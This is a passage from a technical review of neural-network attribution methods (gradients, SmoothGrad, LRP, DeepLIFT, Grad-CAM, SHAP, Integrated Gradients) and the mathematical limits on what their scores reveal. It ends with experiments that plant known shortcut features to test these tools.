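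They also proved that the similarity halves with each layer. The gradient is a sum over routes through the network, and a route counts only if every unit on it is active. For a typical pair of inputs in such a network, half the units in a layer are active for each input, but only a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of one input's routes that also count for the other. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, or about 1/1,000 after 10 layers and 1/17,000,000 after 24.

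Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In such networks, with the usual normalisation, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 for a 100-layer network of this kind, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

The proofs cover untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect less shattering after training. Smilkov and colleagues found sharp fluctuations in a trained image network, though they illustrated them with a single pixel. They gradually changed a photograph into a slightly altered copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the pixel's slopes changed substantially. According to the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the gradient changes much faster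 than the prediction, which makes explanations based on it noisy.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have skip connections, but the proofs do not cover their attention layers, where the input determines how much each of its parts influences the others. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that for an image transformer, maps made by sending ordinary gradients through the attention layers located objects less well (0.624) than maps made by holding the attention pattern fixed (0.711). The lower score is consistent with a noisy gradient but does not show that shattering is the cause.

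### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging out the fluctuations. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a saliency map $M$ for the noisy copy, and repeats this $n$ times:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that the maps looked best when the noise level $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and changed little beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. In a random sample of 200 images, the researchers found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They judged by eye because no correct map existed for comparison, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing removes accurate information about that decision. Other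 researchers have since tested such maps by randomising the network's weights.

Researchers also disagree about the cause of the speckle. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, attribute it to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLU units. Instead of averaging over noisy copies, they block weak signals at each layer during the backward pass. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that SmoothGrad adds noise of its own, because some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range. It estimates this added noise at up to 12.6%, measured as the probability of leaving that range.

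SmoothGrad doesn't solve saturation either. At x = 2 in the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never reaches the sloping part below x = 1, so the average slope stays close to zero. Increasing the standard deviation to 1 raises the average slope to only 0.16.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes back the output score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the prediction. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

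$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k .$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $R$ is relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Without the constant 1 in the loan formula, the applicant's output is 3. Her income contributed 6 to the ReLU unit and her debt contributed −3, so the rule gives income 3 × 6/3 = 6 and debt 3 × (−3)/3 = −3. Gradient × input gives the same numbers, and Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules generally match it up to a scaling factor. This similarity casts doubt on the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP avoids the problem of zero gradients. In the saturation example, the only hidden unit outputs zero at x = 2, so the basic rule passes no relevance back to x.

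Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and accept that the rules satisfying them will give different scores. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value near zero. The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, multiplying the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β. With α = 1 and β = 0, the applicant's income gets 3 and her debt gets 0. Both this split and the basic rule's add up to 3, but only the basic rule shows that debt counted against her.

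Users often mix LRP rules within one network. The study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule for the final layer of its tissue classifier and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the software must have a rule for each type of layer. Transformers need special rules to keep the total relevance constant.

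### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the input and a reference input and records how much each unit's value differs. It then passes these differences back through the network. At each ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input.

In the saturation example, with a reference of x = 0, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of output change to input change is −1/−2 = 0.5. Passing this ratio back gives x a score of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients, but with a single backward pass.

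The two methods can differ in larger networks. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that always give the same output. For inputs that are never negative, they amount to

$$\max(0,\ x_1 - 1 - x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(0,\ \max(0,\ x_1 - 1) - x_2\big).$$

At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's scores therefore depend partly on how the network is built, as do LRP's. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, SmoothGrad and SHAP do not have this problem.

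The Rescale rule can also hide interactions between inputs. When a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the rule gives that input all the credit, as Integrated Gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading. Their alternative, RevealCancel, applies Shapley's idea inside each ReLU by averaging the effect of the positive changes with and without the negative ones. In this example, it gives each input half the credit.

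Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences, where one label required two short patterns to appear together. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the required patterns a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input at choosing which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. They took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on that data set.

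### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of small maps that show where the network found a given pattern. Early layers respond to simple patterns and late ones to larger parts of objects, and the late maps still preserve rough positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last stack and compute

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

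where $A^k$ is the $k$-th map and $\alpha_k$ is the average slope of the class score over all positions in that map. If a map for stripes has a weight of 0.8 and a map for water has a weight of −0.2, a place where they read 5 and 1 gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. The final step sets negative values to zero, because these places probably belong to other classes.

Grad-CAM's map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the VGG image network, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. It can show that the network relied on a cat's head, but not whether the ears or the stripes mattered. However, the map depends clearly on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals while working backward through the network, gives nearly identical maps for both. Selvaraju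 and colleagues also multiply the two kinds of map to get fine detail in the region Grad-CAM highlights.

Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM's maps had an error rate of 56.5%, against 61.1% for boxes drawn from Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps on the same network. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified. Grad-CAM works only on networks with convolutional layers and takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its maps resembled those from occlusion but took a small fraction of the computation.

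### Costs and guarantees

| Tool | Quantity computed | Reference used | Passes through the network | Properties guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Size of the slope at the input | None | 1 forward, 1 backward | Implementation invariance |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope map over noisy copies | None, but the user sets a noise level | About 50 forward, 50 backward | Implementation invariance |
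| Integrated Gradients | Average slope between baseline and input, times the distance | Baseline chosen by the user | Usually 20–300 forward and as many backward | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity, dummy, implementation invariance, symmetry |
| LRP | Output score, divided among units layer by layer | None chosen; the basic rule implies an input of zeros | 1 forward, 1 backward | Scores add up to the output, apart from any share lost to constants |
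| DeepLIFT | Difference in output, divided among units layer by layer | Reference chosen by the user | 2 forward, 1 backward | Completeness, sensitivity |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of late convolutional maps | None | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | None of these |

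## Mathematical results on what the scores can reveal

Even a tool that computes its scores exactly can give the same scores to models that behave very differently. The table compares three small models at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Shapley scores at (1, 1) | Effect of switching one feature back to 0 |
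|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product: $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Sum: $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exactly one on: $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | +1 |

The product and the sum get identical scores, although switching off one feature removes all of the product's output and only half of the sum's. The third model outputs 1 when exactly one feature is on. Each feature adds 1 if it is switched on first and subtracts 1 if it is switched on second, so both Shapley scores are zero. A model that always outputs 0 would get the same scores, yet changing either feature flips the third model's output.

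Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers as Shapley's rule in all three cases. In the third model, the slope for each feature falls from 1 to −1 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and averages zero. The plain gradient at (1, 1) differs between all three models, with slopes of 1, 0.5 and −1 for each feature. These slopes also predict the last column correctly, but only because each model changes at a constant rate when one feature moves.

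### Scores for groups of features

Bordt and von Luxburg worked out what a Shapley score leaves out. Given a rule for filling in absent features, any model's prediction splits into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the features together. A pair's term is the two features' joint effect beyond their separate effects. At (1, 1), the product has only a pair term of 1, the sum has two single-feature terms of 0.5, and the third model has two single-feature terms of 1 and a pair term of −2.

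The Shapley score of feature $i$ divides every term equally among the features in it:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \frac{1}{d} f_{12\ldots d}.$$

For the product this gives 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, and for the third model it gives 1 + ½ × (−2) = 0. A feature can therefore take part in many interactions and still score zero if their signs differ. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that you can't tell from individual Shapley scores whether a model adds up separate effects or combines its features in complicated ways.

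To remedy this, Bordt and von Luxburg also report scores for groups of features. Their *n*-Shapley values cover every group of up to *n* features. With *n* = 1 these are the ordinary Shapley scores, and with *n* = 2 they separate out the pairs, as Tree SHAP's table of interactions does. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if no interaction in the model involves more than *n* features, the *n*-Shapley values recover all the model's terms exactly. Scores for single features and pairs are therefore enough to compute the output of each of the three small models for any combination of features on and off.

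A large collection of ordinary scores can also hint at interactions in the model. If the method fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, different scores for the same income mean that the model contains interactions, since an additive model's scores all lie on one curve. Bordt and von Luxburg saw this scatter for a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicted income from ten features. As they moved to higher-order scores, the points settled onto a clear curve.

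The theorem helps much less with networks that have thousands of interacting inputs. Ten features form 1,023 groups, which a computer can handle. But a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, too many scores for anyone to read even if a computer produced them. The user also doesn't know in advance how high the order must be. A random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) with only ten features relied on interactions of very high order.

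High-order terms are also hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, whose output alternates between 0 and 1, so that all the effect comes from one joint interaction. They could measure a three-feature interaction precisely. With seven features, they could reliably detect the interaction but not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples, although they tried up to a million. Using too few samples also produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features. Researchers have also measured interactions in language models, where the larger number of inputs makes both problems worse.

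### Correlated features

Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem holds for the marginal way of filling in absent features, which copies them from background rows without regard to the known ones. The conditional way copies them only from rows that match the known values. In symbols, for a set $S$ of known features,

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

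where $\bar S$ stands for the absent features. If the features are independent, the two formulas agree. If they are correlated, the two can disagree about whether a feature matters at all.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example, in which a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second. In the data, both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. For an input of (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. With marginal filling, the first feature gets the whole difference of 0.5 and the second gets zero. With conditional filling, knowing that the second feature is 1 also reveals that the first is 1, so each feature gets 0.25 even though the model never uses the second.

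Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal method correct. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so the effect of an input is what happens when someone sets that input and leaves the others alone. This reasoning requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with conditional averages, but used marginal averages as an approximation because conditional ones are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages should have been the definition, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

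However, a lender may leave ethnicity out of its model and still discriminate through postcodes. An auditor looking for such indirect influence may prefer a method that credits a feature for what it reveals about others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe this disagreement and call the choice between methods a catch-22, because each way of filling in features has its own serious fault.

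The conditional method makes the scores depend on which columns are in the table. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For an input with both at +1, the output is 1, the average output is 0, and each feature scores 0.5. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B. Under the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, A's score rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. The predictions are the same, but B and its copy together get 1/3, whereas B alone got 1/2. If B were ethnicity and C a perfect stand-in for it, two audits of the same decisions could reach different figures because only one included C.

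Conditional scores are also difficult to compute, because each of the $2^d$ subsets needs its own model of how the absent features relate to the known ones. Frye and colleagues propose using causal knowledge to reduce the arbitrariness, for example by giving all the credit to a cause and none to its exact copy. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the user already knows about the causes.

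Marginal filling avoids the problem of unused features but runs the model on cases that can't exist. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the third column of a table is the product of the first two. These could be monthly pay, months worked and total earnings. The method might keep an applicant's monthly pay of $3,000 and her ten months of work but copy total earnings of $90,000 from someone else. The model saw no such row in training, so its output on that row is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants, but the output still affects their feature-influence scores. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial rows that SHAP uses.

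Marginal scores describe how the model responds to its inputs, and conditional scores describe what the inputs reveal about its output. Neither shows what would happen if an applicant earned more, because a real rise in pay would also change her total earnings and perhaps her debt. Predicting the outcome of a real change requires knowing which other features will change with it.

Even exact scores for a linear model can be misunderstood when features are correlated. Suppose one sensor measures a patient's temperature plus a disturbance from the room, and a second sensor measures only the disturbance. The best formula for the patient's temperature subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to fever, yet its coefficient is −1 and it gets a non-zero score whenever it differs from the baseline. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs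 formalization* reviews proofs that gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP all give non-zero scores to suppressors. These scores are faithful, because the model does use the second sensor, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that room conditions are a symptom of fever. The result therefore matters most to scientists who use scores to look for causes of disease.

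### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

When two features carry almost the same information, a model can rely on either one and be equally accurate. Chance events in training determine which feature it uses more. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use this to prove a limit on rankings of features by overall importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP score over many cases. When features are strongly related, no such ranking can simultaneously match each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order.

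The proof is short. Suppose one training run produces a model that gives income more weight than savings, and another run produces a model that gives savings more weight. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is the same for both models, it is wrong about the second. For two interchangeable features, each order is equally likely, so two runs disagree half the time. Caraker and colleagues report a 48% disagreement rate on a breast cancer data set and unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

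The preprint's main theorem is easy to check by hand, but other parts need more caution. Boosted trees are trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and one formula predicts how unevenly they use two correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The preprint also misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although SHAP satisfies both.

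*Signal or noise?* reports similar instability in neural networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points gave influence maps with an average correlation of only 0.52. The study compares this with implementation invariance, but that property applies only to networks that give the same output for every input. These networks were only similar in accuracy. Their maps could differ because the networks rely on different parts of the signal, in which case faithful scores should differ too.

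Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. They found this reduced reversals to below 1%. Researchers can use the average to learn which features models of this kind tend to use, but it doesn't explain why a bank's one deployed model rejected an applicant, because that model may rely on savings even if the other 24 rely on income.

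### Why the scores can't reveal nearby behaviour

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) applies to a single trained model and doesn't require correlated features. It covers any method whose scores have both completeness and linearity, including SHAP with marginal filling and Integrated Gradients. It concerns whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the output responds when a feature moves slightly up or down from its current value.

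Suppose a loan model uses only income, the applicant's income is 5, and the baseline income is 2. The table gives the outputs of two possible models, which follow straight lines between the listed points.

| Income | 2 (baseline) | 4 | 5 (applicant) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both models give the applicant a 2 and the baseline a 1, so by completeness the income score must be 1 in both cases. Yet a raise would improve her result under model A and worsen it under model B, so a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature increases the output. Changing a model's output at the baseline, far from the applicant, can also produce any other score. If either model gave the baseline a 2, the income score would be 0, and if it gave the baseline a 5, the score would be −3, even though the model would treat incomes between 4 and 6 exactly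 as before.

The proof generalises this construction. Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour of the model within a distance $\delta$ of the input, and any number as the desired score. They then change the model outside that neighbourhood until the score equals that number. This works because completeness makes the total of the scores depend on the model's average output over the baseline, which these changes can shift freely. Adding features doesn't prevent this, because linearity gives each feature in an additive model the score it would have on its own.

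The construction assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the type of model is flexible enough to include the bent versions. The first assumption usually holds, because a black image or a sample of training data is rarely confined to the area right around one input. The second holds for ReLU networks of modest size but not for linear models, which is why scores work for linear models. Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't make the scores reliable. In the table, neither model's output changes by more than one point per unit of income.

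To state the result, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. For every rule that bases its answer on the scores alone,

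$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Choosing between the two hypotheses by coin flip gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always choosing the first hypothesis gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. The sum is 1 in both cases, and no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee a higher one.

In 2019, Srinivas and Fleuret proved a related limitation of complete methods. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, a user might want scores that depend only on the coefficients that apply there, so that all inputs in the region get the same explanation. No complete method can do this, because the scores have to account for the whole difference in output from the baseline, and that difference varies from one input to the next.

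### Wrong signs in a simple family of models

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied models with one feature and the formula $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply. The researchers compared the sign of the score at $x = 1$ with the slope's sign there, which shows whether a small increase in $x$ raises or lowers the output.

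With $n = 2$ and $a = 1$, the model is $x^2 - x$. Its slope at $x = 1$ is 1, so increasing the feature raises the output. If the baseline has an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6, the average prediction over it is 0.6. The prediction at $x = 1$ is 0, so the score is −0.6. A user who concluded from the negative score that decreasing the feature would raise the output would be wrong.

In general, the slope is positive when $a$ is above $1/n$, while the score is positive only when $a$ is above $1/(1 - m)$, where $m$ is the baseline average of $x^n$. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that $m$ lies between 0.5 and 1, which puts the second threshold above 2. The slope and the score have opposite signs for every $a$ between the two thresholds. About 29% of a normal distribution lies between 0.5 and 2 alone, so the error rate is always above 25%, and it stays below 50%. Better software couldn't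 reduce these errors, because the scores are already exact. The rate depends on the choice of formula, distribution and baseline, and it isn't an estimate for real networks.

### Experiments on eight data sets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets: five tables (on wine, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three collections of small images (handwritten digits, items of clothing and everyday objects). They computed scores for 20 examples per network. To get the correct answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of each example for each feature, changing only that feature, by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

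They set two tasks. The first, which researchers call recourse, was to use the score's sign and size to tell whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. An applicant who wants to improve her result needs to know this. The second was to use only the score's size to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. A developer faces this question when checking whether a network relies on a shortcut such as a watermark.

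SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but a user could not have known from the data which to pick. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than random guessing on only some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to random guessing on the images.

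The image results are the weakest part of this evidence. Each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers tested ten random pixels per image. Changing one pixel by a tenth of its range hardly affects an image network's output, and smaller changes sometimes made no measurable difference. A doctor would want to know whether the network relies on a patch of lung or a hospital's mark, but the experiment didn't test regions of that size. SHAP was at a further disadvantage because the software scored pixels by blocking out whole groups of them, while the correct answers came from changing each pixel on its own.

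All the networks were also small by current standards, and those for everyday objects classified only 80% of images correctly. The theorem covers larger networks too, because they can represent everything that small ones can, but the measured error rates may not apply to them. The theorem doesn't rule out that training might produce models whose distant and nearby behaviour are related closely enough for the scores to be informative, but it does mean that a user needs some evidence of such a relation before relying on the scores. The results on the five tables suggest that this relation can be missing even in ordinary small networks.

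### What gradients can establish

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the income example, the slope at 5 is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which gives the right answer for any raise up to 6. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for small enough changes, the gradient can always distinguish a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that isn't. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this however small the change is, because their scores still depend on the distant baseline.

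The proof fixes the size of a "small enough" change separately for each model, and the gradient doesn't show where the slope will change. Two smooth models can have the same slope at an income of 5, and one of them can reverse direction at 5.01. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this strict standard, a gradient isn't informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and neither is SHAP if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree.

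Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations do become informative, which involve knowing something about the model beforehand. In the earlier examples, someone who knows that a model has no interactions can recover its curves from SHAP scores, and someone who knows how quickly a model's slope can change can work out how far to trust the gradient. For a large network, the user generally has neither kind of knowledge, and the scores don't provide it.

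Two other theorems limit what any list of scores can reveal. In 2022 Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that the scores from any tool that works by altering the input describe the model badly in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues include SHAP and Integrated Gradients among these tools. LIME's fitted slopes for the ReLU function illustrate why this happens, since no single slope suited both narrow and wide intervals. Bilodeau and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that the mismatch can occur right around the input the user asked about.

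Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, also in 2022, found a conflict between giving useful advice and giving stable explanations. Suppose a bank approves requests for less than $20,000 or more than $40,000, which go to different departments, and rejects everything in between. Someone asking for $29,900 is closer to approval if she lowers the amount, and someone asking for $30,100 is closer if she raises it. If the score's sign always shows the direction of the nearest approval, the score has to jump from negative to positive at $30,000. Users and researchers often want similar inputs to get similar scores, but a score that changes gradually must pass through zero, where an applicant can't tell from it whether to raise or lower the amount. The conflict arises only near such turning points, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at every input.

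### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to find out how a model would respond to a change is to make the change and run the model again. An applicant who wants to know whether a $5,000 raise would get her the loan needs one run with the new income. This requires no baseline, and the run already includes all interactions between features. Similarly, a developer can cover a watermark in an image and compare the outputs with and without it.

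More runs are necessary when the user doesn't know which change to try. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many it takes to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature anywhere within a range of width $\delta$. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least $\varepsilon$. Testing $n$ random values in the range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

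$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each test has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five tests detect it with probability $1 - 0.6^5 = 0.92$.

The formula relies on the fact that the output can't change abruptly. If it differs by 0.01 at one value, it must still differ a little at every value less than 0.01 away on either side, a stretch that covers 0.02 of the 0.05. But the calculation assumes that this whole stretch lies inside the range. If the output stays flat up to 0.04 and changes only in the last 0.01, each random test has a 20% chance of detecting the effect. Five tests then succeed with probability 0.67, and it takes eleven to get above 0.9. Choosing the values systematically works better than drawing them at random. Three tests at 0.008, 0.025 and 0.042 would always catch such an effect, because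 every value in the range is less than 0.01 from at least one of them.

The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change at once. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues say that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 random tests, though the formula itself gives about 22,000. These figures again assume that the effect lies well inside the range. If it appears only in one corner, where all ten features are near their maximum, random testing would need over 22 million runs. A grid with three values for each feature takes $3^{10}$, or 59,049, runs and misses nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid exponential growth, so an exhaustive search over every pixel of a photograph is infeasible.

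The user also needs to know $L$, the limit on the model's steepness. If $L$ is 10 instead of 1, an effect can fit in a stretch a tenth as wide, and detecting it 90% of the time takes 57 random tests for a single feature. Deep networks can be very steep, and the true limit is often unknown. Direct testing is therefore most reliable for a specific change named in advance. When nobody knows which change to look for, influence scores may still help the user choose which to try first, as long as the user then makes those changes and runs the model.

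### Features that settle a prediction

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have criticised SHAP on logical grounds. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which relevant features have Shapley scores of zero and irrelevant ones have nonzero scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for models with yes/no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one however many features there are.

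*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives one of the simplest cases, a model with an adjustable constant. With one choice of that constant, the model has these outputs.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone determines the output, because the output is 1 whenever that feature is 1. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the first feature's Shapley score is 0 and the second's is 0.25. The average output is 0.75. Fixing the first feature raises it to 1, and fixing only the second raises it to 1.25. The first feature adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is fixed second, which averages to 0. The second adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, which averages to 0.25.

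Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. The second feature affects the output when the first is 0, and Shapley's rule counts those cases. But the user asked about (1, 1), where changing the second feature does nothing and changing the first raises the output to 1.5. For that question, the scores point to the wrong feature. In a larger example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, a small decision tree with four features, the two features that determine the prediction both score 0, while the other two score −0.042 and −0.208. These examples prove that such errors can occur, but not how often they do. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves it to future research to identify which functions have the problem.

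Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the practice of measuring a set of features by the model's average output, not Shapley's rule itself. They propose corrected scores that keep the rule and replace the measure. As a precedent, they cite an index of voting power that Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. In that index, a group of voters counts as 1 if it can pass a motion and as 0 if it can't, and a voter's power is the Shapley score calculated from these values. If a set of features similarly counts as 1 when it guarantees the prediction and as 0 otherwise, the first feature in the table scores 1 and the second scores 0.

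Scores based on this voting principle no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. Calculating them exactly also requires checking that no combination of values for the remaining features would change the prediction, which is difficult for a large network. Marques-Silva and colleagues offer an efficient way to estimate their corrected scores, but describe their experiments as preliminary. The voting principle would correct the false zeros for the model that outputs 1 when exactly one feature is on, because guaranteeing its output at (1, 1) requires both features. However, the product and the sum also require both, so all three models would get a score of 0.5 for each feature.

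## Experiments with a known right answer

An experimenter can't judge whether an influence score is right without knowing which features the model used, and nobody knows this for a deep network trained on ordinary data. Bilodeau and colleagues determined the right answers by changing single features and rerunning the network. Other researchers choose the right answer in advance by adding to the training data a feature that predicts the label, such as an invented word or a mark in the corner of an image. They then train a network on that data and check whether a tool gives the added feature the highest score.

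The network might not use the planted feature, and then a low score for that feature would be correct. So experimenters have to check whether the network uses the feature before they test any tool.

### Two invented words in a film review

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran this kind of experiment on networks that classify text. One version used short film reviews.

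1. They invented two markers, #0 and #1, that occur nowhere in the original reviews. If #0 comes first, the review counts as negative. If #1 comes first, it counts as positive.
2. They copied randomly chosen reviews, inserted both markers at random places, and set each label by the order of the markers, whatever the review said. The copies made the data set 20% larger. They also put single markers into some ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so that one marker alone predicts nothing.
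3. They trained one network on the enlarged data and a second network of the same design on the original data.
4. They tested both networks on new reviews that all contained the pair. Across all versions of the experiment, the networks that had seen the markers in training averaged over 99.9% correct, and the others got 50%, the same as guessing.
5. They ran each tool on the first network and ranked the words of each review by score.
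6. They counted how many of the two markers appeared in the top two places.

Step 4 checks whether the network has learned the rule. An accuracy near 100% means that it has, and the second network's 50% accuracy means that the rest of the text doesn't reveal the label. The first network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average for each data set and type of network.

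The score in step 6 is called precision. For a set $D$ of test reviews and a shortcut of $k$ words,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)\,|}{k}.$$

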